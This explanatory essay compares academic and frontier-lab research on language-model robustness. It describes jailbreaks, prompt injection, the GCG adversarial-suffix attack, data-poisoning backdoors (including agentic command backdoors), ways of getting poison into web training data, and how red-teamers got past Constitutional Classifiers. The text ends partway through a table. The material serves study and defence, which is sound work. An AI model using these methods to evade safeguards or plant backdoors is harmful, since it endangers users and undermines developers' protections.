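# Academic and frontier-lab robustness research: who is best placed to do what

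## What robustness research needs, and who has it

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving as its makers intended while someone tries to make it fail. Early research focused on image classifiers. In 2013 researchers reported that changes to an image too slight for a person to notice could make a classifier get it wrong. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the nonprofit FAR.AI wrote that it knew of no system doing a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Much of the work now concerns large language models, which are used in chatbots and agents. Agents are programs that let a model act for its user by browsing the web, sending email or running code.

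Frontier developers, or labs, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train and deploy the most capable models. Outside researchers study a model without working for its developer. They include academics, nonprofits, government institutes, security firms and individuals with a chatbot account, as well as lab staff testing a rival's model. The labs hold the strongest models and nearly everything connected with them. Outsiders' resources are less obvious, but they largely determine which problems are worth outsiders' time.

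### The attacks

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on language models by what the attacker controls. The scheme is also a rough guide to what a researcher needs in order to study those attacks.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. An attacker only needs to be able to send queries, so anyone with an account can look for one. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. It matters more than a trick that unlocks one answer, because a person trying to build a weapon needs answers to many questions.

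In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. For example, an assistant sorting an inbox might read an email telling it to forward private files. NIST calls this the indirect form and distinguishes it from the direct form, in which the user tries to override the application's instructions. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, a flaw much like the one behind decades-old attacks on databases. A researcher studying injection needs an agent with tools and material for it to read.

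Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants malicious examples in the training data. This can create a backdoor, a hidden trigger that produces a behavior the attacker chose. The trigger can act as a universal jailbreak, and NIST cites work in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and additional safety training. Studying poisoning properly requires training models, which soon becomes expensive.

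An attacker who controls the model's parameters can retrain it to stop refusing. This is always possible with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, inspect and retrain.

Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board and is a founder of the security company Gray Swan. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, he distinguishes third parties who manipulate a user's AI from users who use the AI maliciously themselves. He argues that companies have a clear business reason to fix the first problem, because no firm wants an agent that occasionally uploads its private accounts to the public internet. The commercial motive is presumably weaker for misuse, where the victims are often strangers to both the company and its customer, though Kolter thinks a lot of effort is going into that problem too.

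### The model and the safeguards around it

A chatbot may refuse a question because the developer trained the model to decline it, because a separate classifier blocked the question or the draft answer, because the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) prohibits the topic, or because the model doesn't know the answer. Researchers call input and output classifiers system-level safeguards, a term that also covers account monitoring, identity checks and bans.

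An attack that works on the bare model may therefore fail against the product, and a product may test well only because of one filter. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points to cases where developers report results only with safeguards on. Such results can make a system look less dangerous than it would be if someone found a jailbreak after release.

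Robustness is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works under a stated rule for judging success. Suppose an attack works on 5 percent of attempts and the attacker can try each request 100 times. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success per request would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. The same defense could therefore have a rate of 5 percent or 99 percent, depending on whether it is measured per attempt or per request. The rate also depends on whether the attack is adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the particular defense it is meant to defeat. Testing a defense only against older attacks gives little evidence that it is robust.

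### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, a researcher sees only inputs and outputs, but can still run test questions, write jailbreaks by hand, search automatically for inputs that work, and try attacks developed on another model in case they transfer. These tests measure whether the system people use can be made to misbehave. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing on the grounds that its results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice and that no informative audit can do without them.

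*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the weaknesses of black-box testing. The space of possible inputs is too large to cover, so the result depends heavily on what the tester thought to try. The tester also cannot study an input or output filter separately from the model behind it. Rare failures are especially hard to find. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester needs about 30,000 queries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one, and a commercial account may hit its rate limit long before that.

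Grey-box access adds signals or settings. The most useful is probably the log-probability, the score a model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. Researchers can use it to estimate how likely a given answer is without waiting for the model to produce it. Charnock and colleagues also classify two other abilities as grey-box access. The first is seeing how the safety classifiers responded, which shows which layer stopped an attack. The second is fine-tuning the model on the researcher's own data, which can expose harmful abilities that refusal training had hidden. Developers have a reason to withhold these signals, because log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and details of its architecture.

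White-box access means being able to see and change a model's weights and other internals. Gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would shift the output, let a researcher search for attacks far more efficiently than by trial and error. Activations, the model's internal states as it processes text, can reveal information that its output leaves out. A researcher with this access can also test a classifier separately from the model. White-box attacks can turn up dangerous capabilities that input-output testing misses, and a defense that survives them offers stronger assurance. However, they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users of a closed model would succeed, since those users have no gradients.

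Papers define black-box and grey-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as a grey-box technique, but Casper and colleagues do not. Charnock and colleagues also include under black-box access a "helpful-only" model, one without refusal training, and the option to turn classifiers off. Two teams can therefore both truthfully report black-box tests when one has attacked a shipped product and the other has queried a model without these safeguards that customers will never see.

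Another kind of access covers documentation, training data, source code and the findings of internal tests, rather than the model itself. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access. Researchers also need time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

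### Who has what

Robustness research can require more than access to the model. Some problems need training runs or large amounts of computing power. Others need production traffic (the record of what real users and attackers type) or the authority to change a product that millions of people use. Research can also need freedom to publish and independence from the company under test, and labs have less of both. The table shows what each group usually has without a special agreement.

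| Input | Academics | Nonprofits | Government institutes | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Open-weight models only | Open-weight models; a few groups get early queries to closed ones | Open-weight models; some get early queries to closed ones | All of their own models |
| Training runs | Fine-tuning and small models | Fine-tuning and small models | Fine-tuning and small models | Full frontier runs |
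| Compute | University clusters, cloud credits | Rented, usually on grants | National supercomputers in some countries | The largest clusters |
| Production traffic | None | None | None | Their own users' |
| Safeguard internals | None | Occasionally, under contract | Occasionally, by agreement | Full |
| Authority to ship a fix | None over closed products | None over closed products | None directly | Full |
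| Freedom to publish | High, within terms of service | High, except on privileged access | Limited by security rules and agreements | The company decides |
| Independence | High, unless a lab pays them | Varies with funding and reliance on lab access | High towards labs, lower towards ministers | None over their own models |

Companies have much more compute than governments and universities, and the gap has been growing. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year between 2019 and March 2025, while that of the leading government and academic systems grew 1.9-fold. At those rates, the ratio between them grows by about 40 percent a year. The largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22 percent of the performance of the largest known industrial one.

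This matters less for attackers than it might seem, because breaking a system can take much less compute than building it. FAR.AI's researchers trained a program to beat the Go-playing system KataGo with less than 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 97 percent of its games against a superhuman version. A DeepMind team attacked AlphaZero, the company's own game-playing system, in a similar way, using an in-house replica.

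Information has become scarcer as well. Industry produced over 90 percent of the notable models of 2025, according to the United Nations University, and developers no longer disclose training code, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive ones. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI finds that frontier labs have stopped reporting parameter counts. Without these details, outside researchers often cannot tell whether a weakness comes from the training data or the model's size.

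In *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Purdue computer engineer Saurabh Bagchi compares the two. Industry has the compute, the data and the large, well-paid teams. In the second half of the essay, he argues that academia's main advantage is the freedom to say publicly that a product is broken, something company researchers often aren't allowed to do. Bagchi is an academic making the case for academia, and he offers more anecdotes than evidence, but his basic point about incentives is hard to dispute.

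*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how terms of service written to stop misuse also limit that freedom, because researchers who test in good faith fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. It recommends safe harbors, which are promises not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith and within stated rules. Academics also vary in how independent they are of industry. Bagchi notes that many in fashionable areas hold part-time industrial posts, and Kolter would fit in several columns of the table, given his university department, OpenAI board seat and security company.

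### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage, a standard idea in economics, should decide who does what. A team has an absolute advantage at a task if it gets more of it done than other teams in the same time, and a comparative advantage if it gives up less other work to do it. The table therefore doesn't imply that labs should do nearly everything.

In an example with invented numbers, a lab team can produce either 10 units of attack-finding or 10 units of work on a production classifier in a month. An academic team can produce either 4 units of attack-finding or 0.5 units of classifier work. The lab is better at both, but it gives up only 1 unit of attack-finding for each unit of classifier work, while the academics give up 8 (4 ÷ 0.5).

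Suppose each team splits its month evenly between finding attacks and building classifiers. The lab produces 5 units of each. The academics add 2 units of attack-finding and 0.25 of classifier work, for totals of 7 and 5.25. If the academics instead spend the whole month on attacks, they produce 2 more units of attack-finding. The lab makes up the missing 0.25 of classifier work by giving up 0.25 of attack-finding. Total classifier work stays at 5.25, and total attack-finding rises from 7 to 8.75, even though the academics, who are less productive at finding attacks than the lab, now do a larger share of it.

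The ratio matters here, and it depends partly on access. If the lab opened its classifiers to the academics and their output rose from 0.5 units to 4, they would give up one unit of attack-finding for each unit they produced, just as the lab does, and the gain from specializing would disappear. Academics' apparent talent for attacks is probably due partly to their limited access to the defenses.

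The market already looks a little like this. Kolter says the big labs buy Gray Swan's assessment tools, including a public arena where people try to break models, but want to build reliability into their products in-house because it is core technology. He was describing his own company's business, which is a reason for some caution.

The trade model also fails for safety checks because it treats a unit of work as the same good whoever produces it. If a lab's team attacks the lab's own classifier and announces that it held, readers have to trust the company's choice of which tests to run and which results to release. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2024, developers did most evaluations of proprietary systems themselves and disclosed methods and outcomes selectively. Even a weaker outside team can provide an independent check, which the lab cannot do for itself however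 skilled its staff are.

Some work is also impossible without access. An academic group with no production logs cannot measure how often real users attempt jailbreaks, no matter how much money or how many students it has. In such cases, the model is of little use beyond showing that the lab must do the work, and the work won't get done if the lab chooses not to do it.

Finally, the model assumes that each side knows what the other has produced. Suppose the lab had already found three of the academics' four units of attacks and kept them to itself. The academics' month of work then added only one new unit. They believed that each unit of classifier work meant giving up 8 units of new attacks, but it really meant giving up 2. Outsiders seldom learn enough to make this correction. OpenAI once gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict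 the company's internal results. Most outsiders get less than that, and even so, no one could tell from the attestation which experiments were a waste of time. Labs, in turn, cannot see outsiders' unpublished attacks.

### What outsiders should do with this

Some people want outside researchers to attack deployed products because these systems can hurt people now, black-box access is enough to begin, and outsiders can publish what a company might prefer to keep quiet. But products change without notice, so a result may be impossible to repeat a month later, and the researcher often cannot tell which layer of the product failed. Critics of recent attack papers also argue that one more jailbreak teaches the field little.

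Others argue that outsiders should do measurable science on open-weight models, where researchers have white-box access, the model stays the same, and anyone can rerun the experiment. Bagchi says that academic work on language models would have progressed very slowly without them. But the results may not transfer to commercial services, because open-weight models are usually weaker than frontier models and, once downloaded, lack the monitoring and account bans that protect a commercial service.

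A third view is that robustness is mostly the developers' job. They have the weights, the traffic and the ability to ship fixes, and a strong commercial reason to use them, at least against prompt injection. FAR.AI made a different argument in 2023, that adversarial robustness had already drawn heavy attention from machine learning researchers for modest progress. It was more excited by alignment methods that would still work if the models involved stayed vulnerable. That argument relied on a decade of work on image classifiers, and it is less clear that it applies to agents and production safeguards. Leaving the work to developers also doesn't settle who would tell the public whether a fix works, and the companies' own claims are weak evidence of that.

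## Open-weight models as test beds

Outside researchers use open-weight models in two ways. Some studies use an open model as a stand-in for a closed one that the researchers cannot inspect, and the results matter only as far as they carry over to the closed model. Other studies are about open models themselves. For example, testing whether a criminal could download a model and strip out its safeguards requires a downloadable model. The worry that open-weight results may not transfer to commercial services applies mainly to the first kind of study.

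### What the weights add

Outside researchers normally use a closed model through an API, which lets their software send the model text and get text back. With an open-weight model, they can also use gradients to guide the search for attacks, and change activations partway through a calculation to attack the model's internal state directly or build a defense that works there. They can also retrain the model, which lets them run controlled experiments where they add a defense to one of two identical copies and attack both.

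Downloaded weights stay the same, while a hosted product can change. If researchers set the software to pick the most likely next word every time, a second team should get almost exactly the same answers.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) attacked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 13 open models, but said little about the OpenAI results. They couldn't tell whether OpenAI had already patched its models against the attack, or what filters and system prompts it was using. Partly because of problems like this, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that academics should put reproducible work on open models ahead of record-setting attacks on proprietary ones.

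### The suffix attack of 2023

The best-known use of open models as stand-ins is in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Kolter was one of the six authors, and two others worked at Google DeepMind. Until then, people had written most chatbot jailbreaks by hand, but the team automated the search for such prompts.

The greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) method adds a string of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) to the end of a harmful request. It searches for a string that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing, because a model that starts that way tends to continue. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change them by small amounts the way they could change the pixels of an image. GCG instead uses gradients to shortlist promising replacement tokens, tests a batch of them, keeps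 the best and repeats. To find a suffix that worked widely, its developers optimized a single one against 25 harmful requests and several open models at once.

The attack worked very well on the open models themselves. A suffix optimized on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, succeeded on 98 percent of 100 new requests, and one optimized on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 84 percent. AutoPrompt, an older and quite similar method, succeeded on 35 percent with the same Llama model.

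The transfer to closed models seems to have been somewhat accidental. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had not set out to attack proprietary chatbots. Co-author Zifan Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT while they were discussing the finding, and it worked. The team then tested 388 harmful requests on five closed models. The table shows the success rates Zou and colleagues reported.

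| Closed model | No attack | Best single short suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different figures for the GPT models, 87.9 and 53.6 percent for the last column. PaLM 2 was also scored more leniently than the other models, because the team sampled eight answers to each request and counted a success if any complied.

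People usually quote the last column, which describes an attacker who gets several tries. No single short suffix worked on half of the requests for any closed model, but a longer one made by joining three together worked on 79.6 percent of requests to GPT-3.5.

The team had another reason to be cautious about the GPT-3.5 result, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, making it in some sense a rough copy of the target. Researchers studying image classifiers had long known that attacks transfer better between a model and its copies than between unrelated models. This might explain some of the gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, but not all of the transfer, since the attacks also worked fairly often on PaLM 2 and Claude 1.

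The team told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing. Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that the researchers had published some suffixes and withheld others. OpenAI thanked them for the disclosure and said it was working on robustness, and Anthropic said there was more work to be done. Knight (2023) reported in WIRED that each company had blocked the published exploits but had not found a general way to block such attacks. Kolter sent Knight new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot, and said the team had thousands of them.

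In this episode, a university team with open models could find the attack, but only the companies could patch the products. Their patches also made the published examples useless for replication, as predicted in the paper.

#### Does it still transfer?

*On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, published in October 2023, soon cast doubt on the transfer claim. It reported that GCG did well on Vicuna-7B, where its suffix had been optimized, and much worse on other models. It also reported that a run took about 12 hours on two A100 graphics processors, which is well within a university's means.

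In a more thorough test, Meade and colleagues optimized new suffixes on the same combinations of open models that the 2023 team had used, then measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful answers on 13 open models. For Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero. Developers had trained all three with preference optimization, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Suffixes did not even transfer reliably between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Suffixes optimized directly on the larger version raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average.

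Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were far more vulnerable to optimized suffixes. One of them had looked safe when nobody was attacking it, giving harmful replies to only about 2 percent of requests across five safety benchmarks.

These results don't contradict the original experiment. Meade and colleagues replicated part of it, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claimed only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes for preference-optimized models, not that none exist. But the broad claim, that a suffix optimized on a few small open models can be expected to break most others, has failed.

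A failed transfer may reflect GCG's limits more than the target model's robustness. When requests failed on GPT-3.5 in the original study, one author spent up to 30 seconds rewording each of them and got nearly all of them through. Schwinn and colleagues argue that automated attacks on language models are still less effective than human jailbreakers and therefore make models look more robust than they are. All of this evidence comes from models from 2023 and early 2024, which are several generations old, so it is a weak basis for estimating transfer to current models.

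### Robustness and scale

GCG has stayed useful longer as a way to measure robustness than as an attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at FAR.AI and their colleagues, used it to test whether models get harder to attack as they grow, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra computing power. The study needed many sizes of the same model, with access to gradients and the ability to retrain each one, which no ordinary API offers.

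The team used two open model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters after conversion into classifiers) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam or a film review is positive. These tasks sacrificed some realism but made success easy to define. An attack succeeded if the model classified an example correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The team could also compare very small models fairly with large ones, since even the smallest could do most of the tasks.

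Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. Increasing the attacker's compute had a much more regular effect, smoothly raising the success rate across models and attacks.

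The team then tried adversarial training, in which they repeatedly attacked a model and added both the successful and unsuccessful attack examples to its training data with the right answers. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and further rounds took it below 5 percent. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute overall because each training step used more.

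Larger models also generalized better, but only to some changes in the attack. The training attacks put their tokens at the end of the input. When the team moved the tokens to 90 percent of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stalled. When the team moved the tokens to the beginning, a fairly simple change, no size of model was reliably protected, even though the defense had looked excellent against the original attack.

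The researchers asked how much attack compute, *A*, it took to reach a 2 percent success rate against a model after adversarial training with compute *D*. The relationship was roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales, so *A* grows roughly in proportion to *D* raised to the power *s*, the slope of the line. If *s* is 1, doubling the defender's compute forces the attacker to double theirs. In the main experiment, on Pythia and spam, *s* was below 1 at every model size. If *s* were 0.5, to take an illustrative value, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

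This favors attackers, but as models grew, the same amount of defense compute also provided more protection. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. It is fair not to rely heavily on that extrapolation, since it goes well beyond the model sizes tested. The finding that size alone doesn't reliably improve robustness has much firmer support.

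### Pretraining outside the labs

Both of those projects started from models that someone else had trained. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did their own pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They studied the open model itself, to find out whether a model that had never read about dangerous biology would be hard to retrain into a dangerous one.

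Their filter began with a list of suspicious biology terms. About 92 percent of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. The strictest version of the filter dropped the rest. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the training compute. The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text, so that they could attribute differences between the models to the missing documents.

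The filtered models knew much less about the target topics than the unfiltered one and did about as well on everything else the team measured. They resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on scientific text about those topics, whereas attackers had typically undone earlier defenses within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, another defense, scrambles how a finished model internally processes harmful material. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly disabled it, but did not have this effect on the filtered models.

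The limits are substantial, and the paper is open about them:

- Filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in front of them, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defense survived fine-tuning combined with supplied information.
- Ten thousand steps is not very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who can do that can probably afford to continue. The authors think good training data may be the real bottleneck, but they didn't test this.
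- The models were small, handled only text and had no training in following instructions. The tests used multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless proxy knowledge rather than anything close to making a weapon.
- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge and not for general tendencies, such as writing toxic text.

On the standard set of four-option questions, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, so the team removed those that other models could answer from the options alone.

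Several frontier developers had said by then that they filtered their pretraining data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained precisely what they removed or how they judged the results. The outside researchers' models were far weaker than the frontier developers' models, but the researchers used them to produce a controlled comparison that anyone can examine. Closed developers could also use the result. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and give trusted users access to a separate database containing it.

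### Shared infrastructure

Open-weight models are free to download but may cost money to run. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which is more than an 80-gigabyte A100 can hold. Computing gradients takes even more memory. Howe and colleagues stopped at 14 billion parameters because of compute limits, although the Qwen2.5 family goes up to 72 billion.

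The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) hosts large open-weight models on shared hardware, and researchers use a software library called NNsight to read and change the models' internals remotely. Its aim is "democratizing access" to those internals, in the words of the full title of *NNsight and NDIF* (2024). Such a service is most useful for work on activations and much less useful to a team that wants to pretrain a model several times.

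Published models can spread the cost of pretraining across many research groups. Pythia offers models in a range of sizes with a consistent design and a public training dataset, and both the scaling study and *Deep Ignorance* built on it. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so another group can study why filtering works without repeating the training. That training still depended on donated processors and a British public computing cluster, and few academic groups can count on either.

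### From open models to closed ones

How much an open-weight model can reveal about a closed one depends partly on how far behind it is. O'Brien and colleagues put the lag between open and closed models at six to twelve months, citing estimates from 2024, and the gap may have changed since. That figure compares the best models of each kind, but researchers often work with much smaller ones, so a typical test bed is further behind the frontier than the figure implies.

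Safety training may matter more than capability. In the suffix experiments, the type of safety training made a large difference even between open models of similar size. A team that tests an attack only on models with weak refusal training will probably overstate the danger to commercial products. Teams can also understate that danger by testing a defense only against attacks developed on those models.

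Experiments on a model's weights alone also leave out the safeguards around a deployed model. Zou and colleagues, for example, suspected that a filter in Claude's chat interface was blocking some requests before they reached the model.

Researchers can rebuild some layers of a company's defenses by putting open classifiers before and after an open model. They can then remove one layer at a time, see which attacks get past several layers together, and give the attacker full knowledge of the design. Howe and colleagues name combinations of defenses as a subject for future work. A replica can expose a flaw in the general design, and other teams can repeat the tests on it. It can't reproduce a company's private training data, thresholds or response to suspicious accounts, so its attack success rate isn't a reliable estimate for the product.

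A researcher who finds an attack on an open model can use an ordinary account to test whether it also works on a closed one, as Wang did, if the terms of service allow it. Defenses are harder to test, because only the developer can install one in a closed product and see whether it still works.

Research on tampering after release mostly avoids these problems. The attacker has the weights and no company monitors how they are used, so a researcher can run the same attack under the same conditions. The main remaining question is whether results from small open models hold for large ones, which outsiders could test directly if they had enough compute.

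## Problems that need control of training and production

A developer can defend its model by filtering the pretraining text, training the model to refuse, running classifiers on live traffic, looking for suspicious accounts, checking who its users are, and retraining after something goes wrong. Outside researchers can imitate most of this work on a small scale, but they can't do any of it on a closed product.

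### Poisoned pretraining data

Pretraining text comes largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. Developers can filter it to remove dangerous knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues did for small models, or to keep out documents attackers have planted. How hard it is to keep these documents out depends partly on how many an attacker needs.

Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. This was somewhat reassuring, because an attacker would have to supply an enormous amount of text to make up 0.1 percent of a frontier model's data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned data to compromise a larger model. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic and the Alan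 Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data to train the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This behavior is harmless and can be measured without further training. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and variations in the amount of clean text.

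At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor and 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up 0.00016 percent of its training tokens, but the backdoor worked about as well in both. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made an open model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result from 161 fine-tuning runs on an open model with 4 billion parameters.

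Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviors. The team also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoor would survive post-training, the later training that turns a model into an assistant or agent.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both a more harmful behavior and realistic post-training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that issue computer commands. The 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of prompts containing the trigger. The figure was 51.9 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 13.1 percent for the 0.6-billion-parameter one.

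Those results are for a trigger that could easily occur in ordinary requests. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's rate was 10.5 percent. When the team cut the poison to 0.0005 percent, or about 500,000 tokens, the rare string worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts in a single training run. Souly and colleagues had needed about 420,000 poisoned tokens for a reliable gibberish backdoor. The two projects differ in many ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that 250 documents would not be enough for every behavior.

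The attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13 percent chance of reaching the final training data. At that rate, an attacker would need to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, which the researchers consider feasible with automated commenting. They studied open datasets, and a lab's private filters could be stricter or looser.

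Only a frontier training run could settle whether the near-constant number holds at frontier scale, with a developer's actual data, filters and post-training. Hu and colleagues say that confirming their trend at that scale would take a larger pretraining budget than they had. If training text grows in proportion to the model, a model with ten times as many parameters takes about 100 times as much compute to train. Developers also have a reason not to plant a backdoor in a model they plan to sell, so any test would probably be a separate run somewhat below the frontier.

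### Safety training

After pretraining, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested how well this training works on its own in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Without classifiers, a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's chatbot model, blocked only 14 percent of synthetic jailbreaks aimed at chemical weapons questions.

The team had discarded prompts that failed on a helpful-only model, so this isn't the success rate of a typical attacker. A second test used a sample of prompts from human red-teamers, people hired or invited to attack the system. These attacks succeeded only about 16 percent of the time on a helpful-only model, probably because many red-teamers had slightly changed what they were asking for when they reworded the questions. The rate was about 14 percent after safety training. An input classifier cut it to 2 percent,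 and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5 percent. Newer models may refuse more reliably, but results like these explain why Anthropic put so much work into classifiers.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Sharma and colleagues built the first generation as follows:

1. They wrote a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language listing the kinds of content to allow and to block. In chemistry, for example, it allowed explanations of household chemicals and blocked help with acquiring restricted ones.
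2. A helpful-only model generated questions covering these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. The team multiplied these examples by translating and paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generated new attacks.
4. They added a pool of harmless requests to reduce false alarms. These came from outside contractors, not from Anthropic's users.
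5. They fine-tuned one language model to classify inputs and another to classify outputs. The output classifier updates its score with every token and can stop an answer partway through.

They chose the classifiers' thresholds using public datasets, including WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Then they measured refusals on a sample of Anthropic's traffic.

#### The first generation

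The published results for the first generation cover two systems. The first was a prototype that guarded against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through a bug bounty, a program that pays people to report flaws, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,700 hours on it (90 percent confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000 in total. Nobody found a jailbreak that made the prototype answer all ten target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

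The second system was much more practical. It cut the success rate of the synthetic chemical weapons jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7 percent more compute. The refusal increase amounts to only 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it was not statistically significant.

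Anthropic then ran a week-long public demo on chemical weapons questions. 339 people spent a combined 3,700 hours or so trying to get through eight questions. Four succeeded, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000. The demo was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

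#### The second generation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) address two weaknesses they found in the older design. Attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. The new design replaces the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities, but cost 50 percent more to run.

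To reduce compute, the team added a linear probe as a first stage. The probe is a simple classifier that runs on the model's activations. It scores every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The larger classifier doesn't have to process most of the traffic, and many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because the probe doesn't refuse anything by itself.

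The production version guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic ran it as a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, scoring live traffic without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05 percent. The table compares the production version with the first generation.

| Measure | First generation (2025) | Second generation (2026) |
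|---|---|---|
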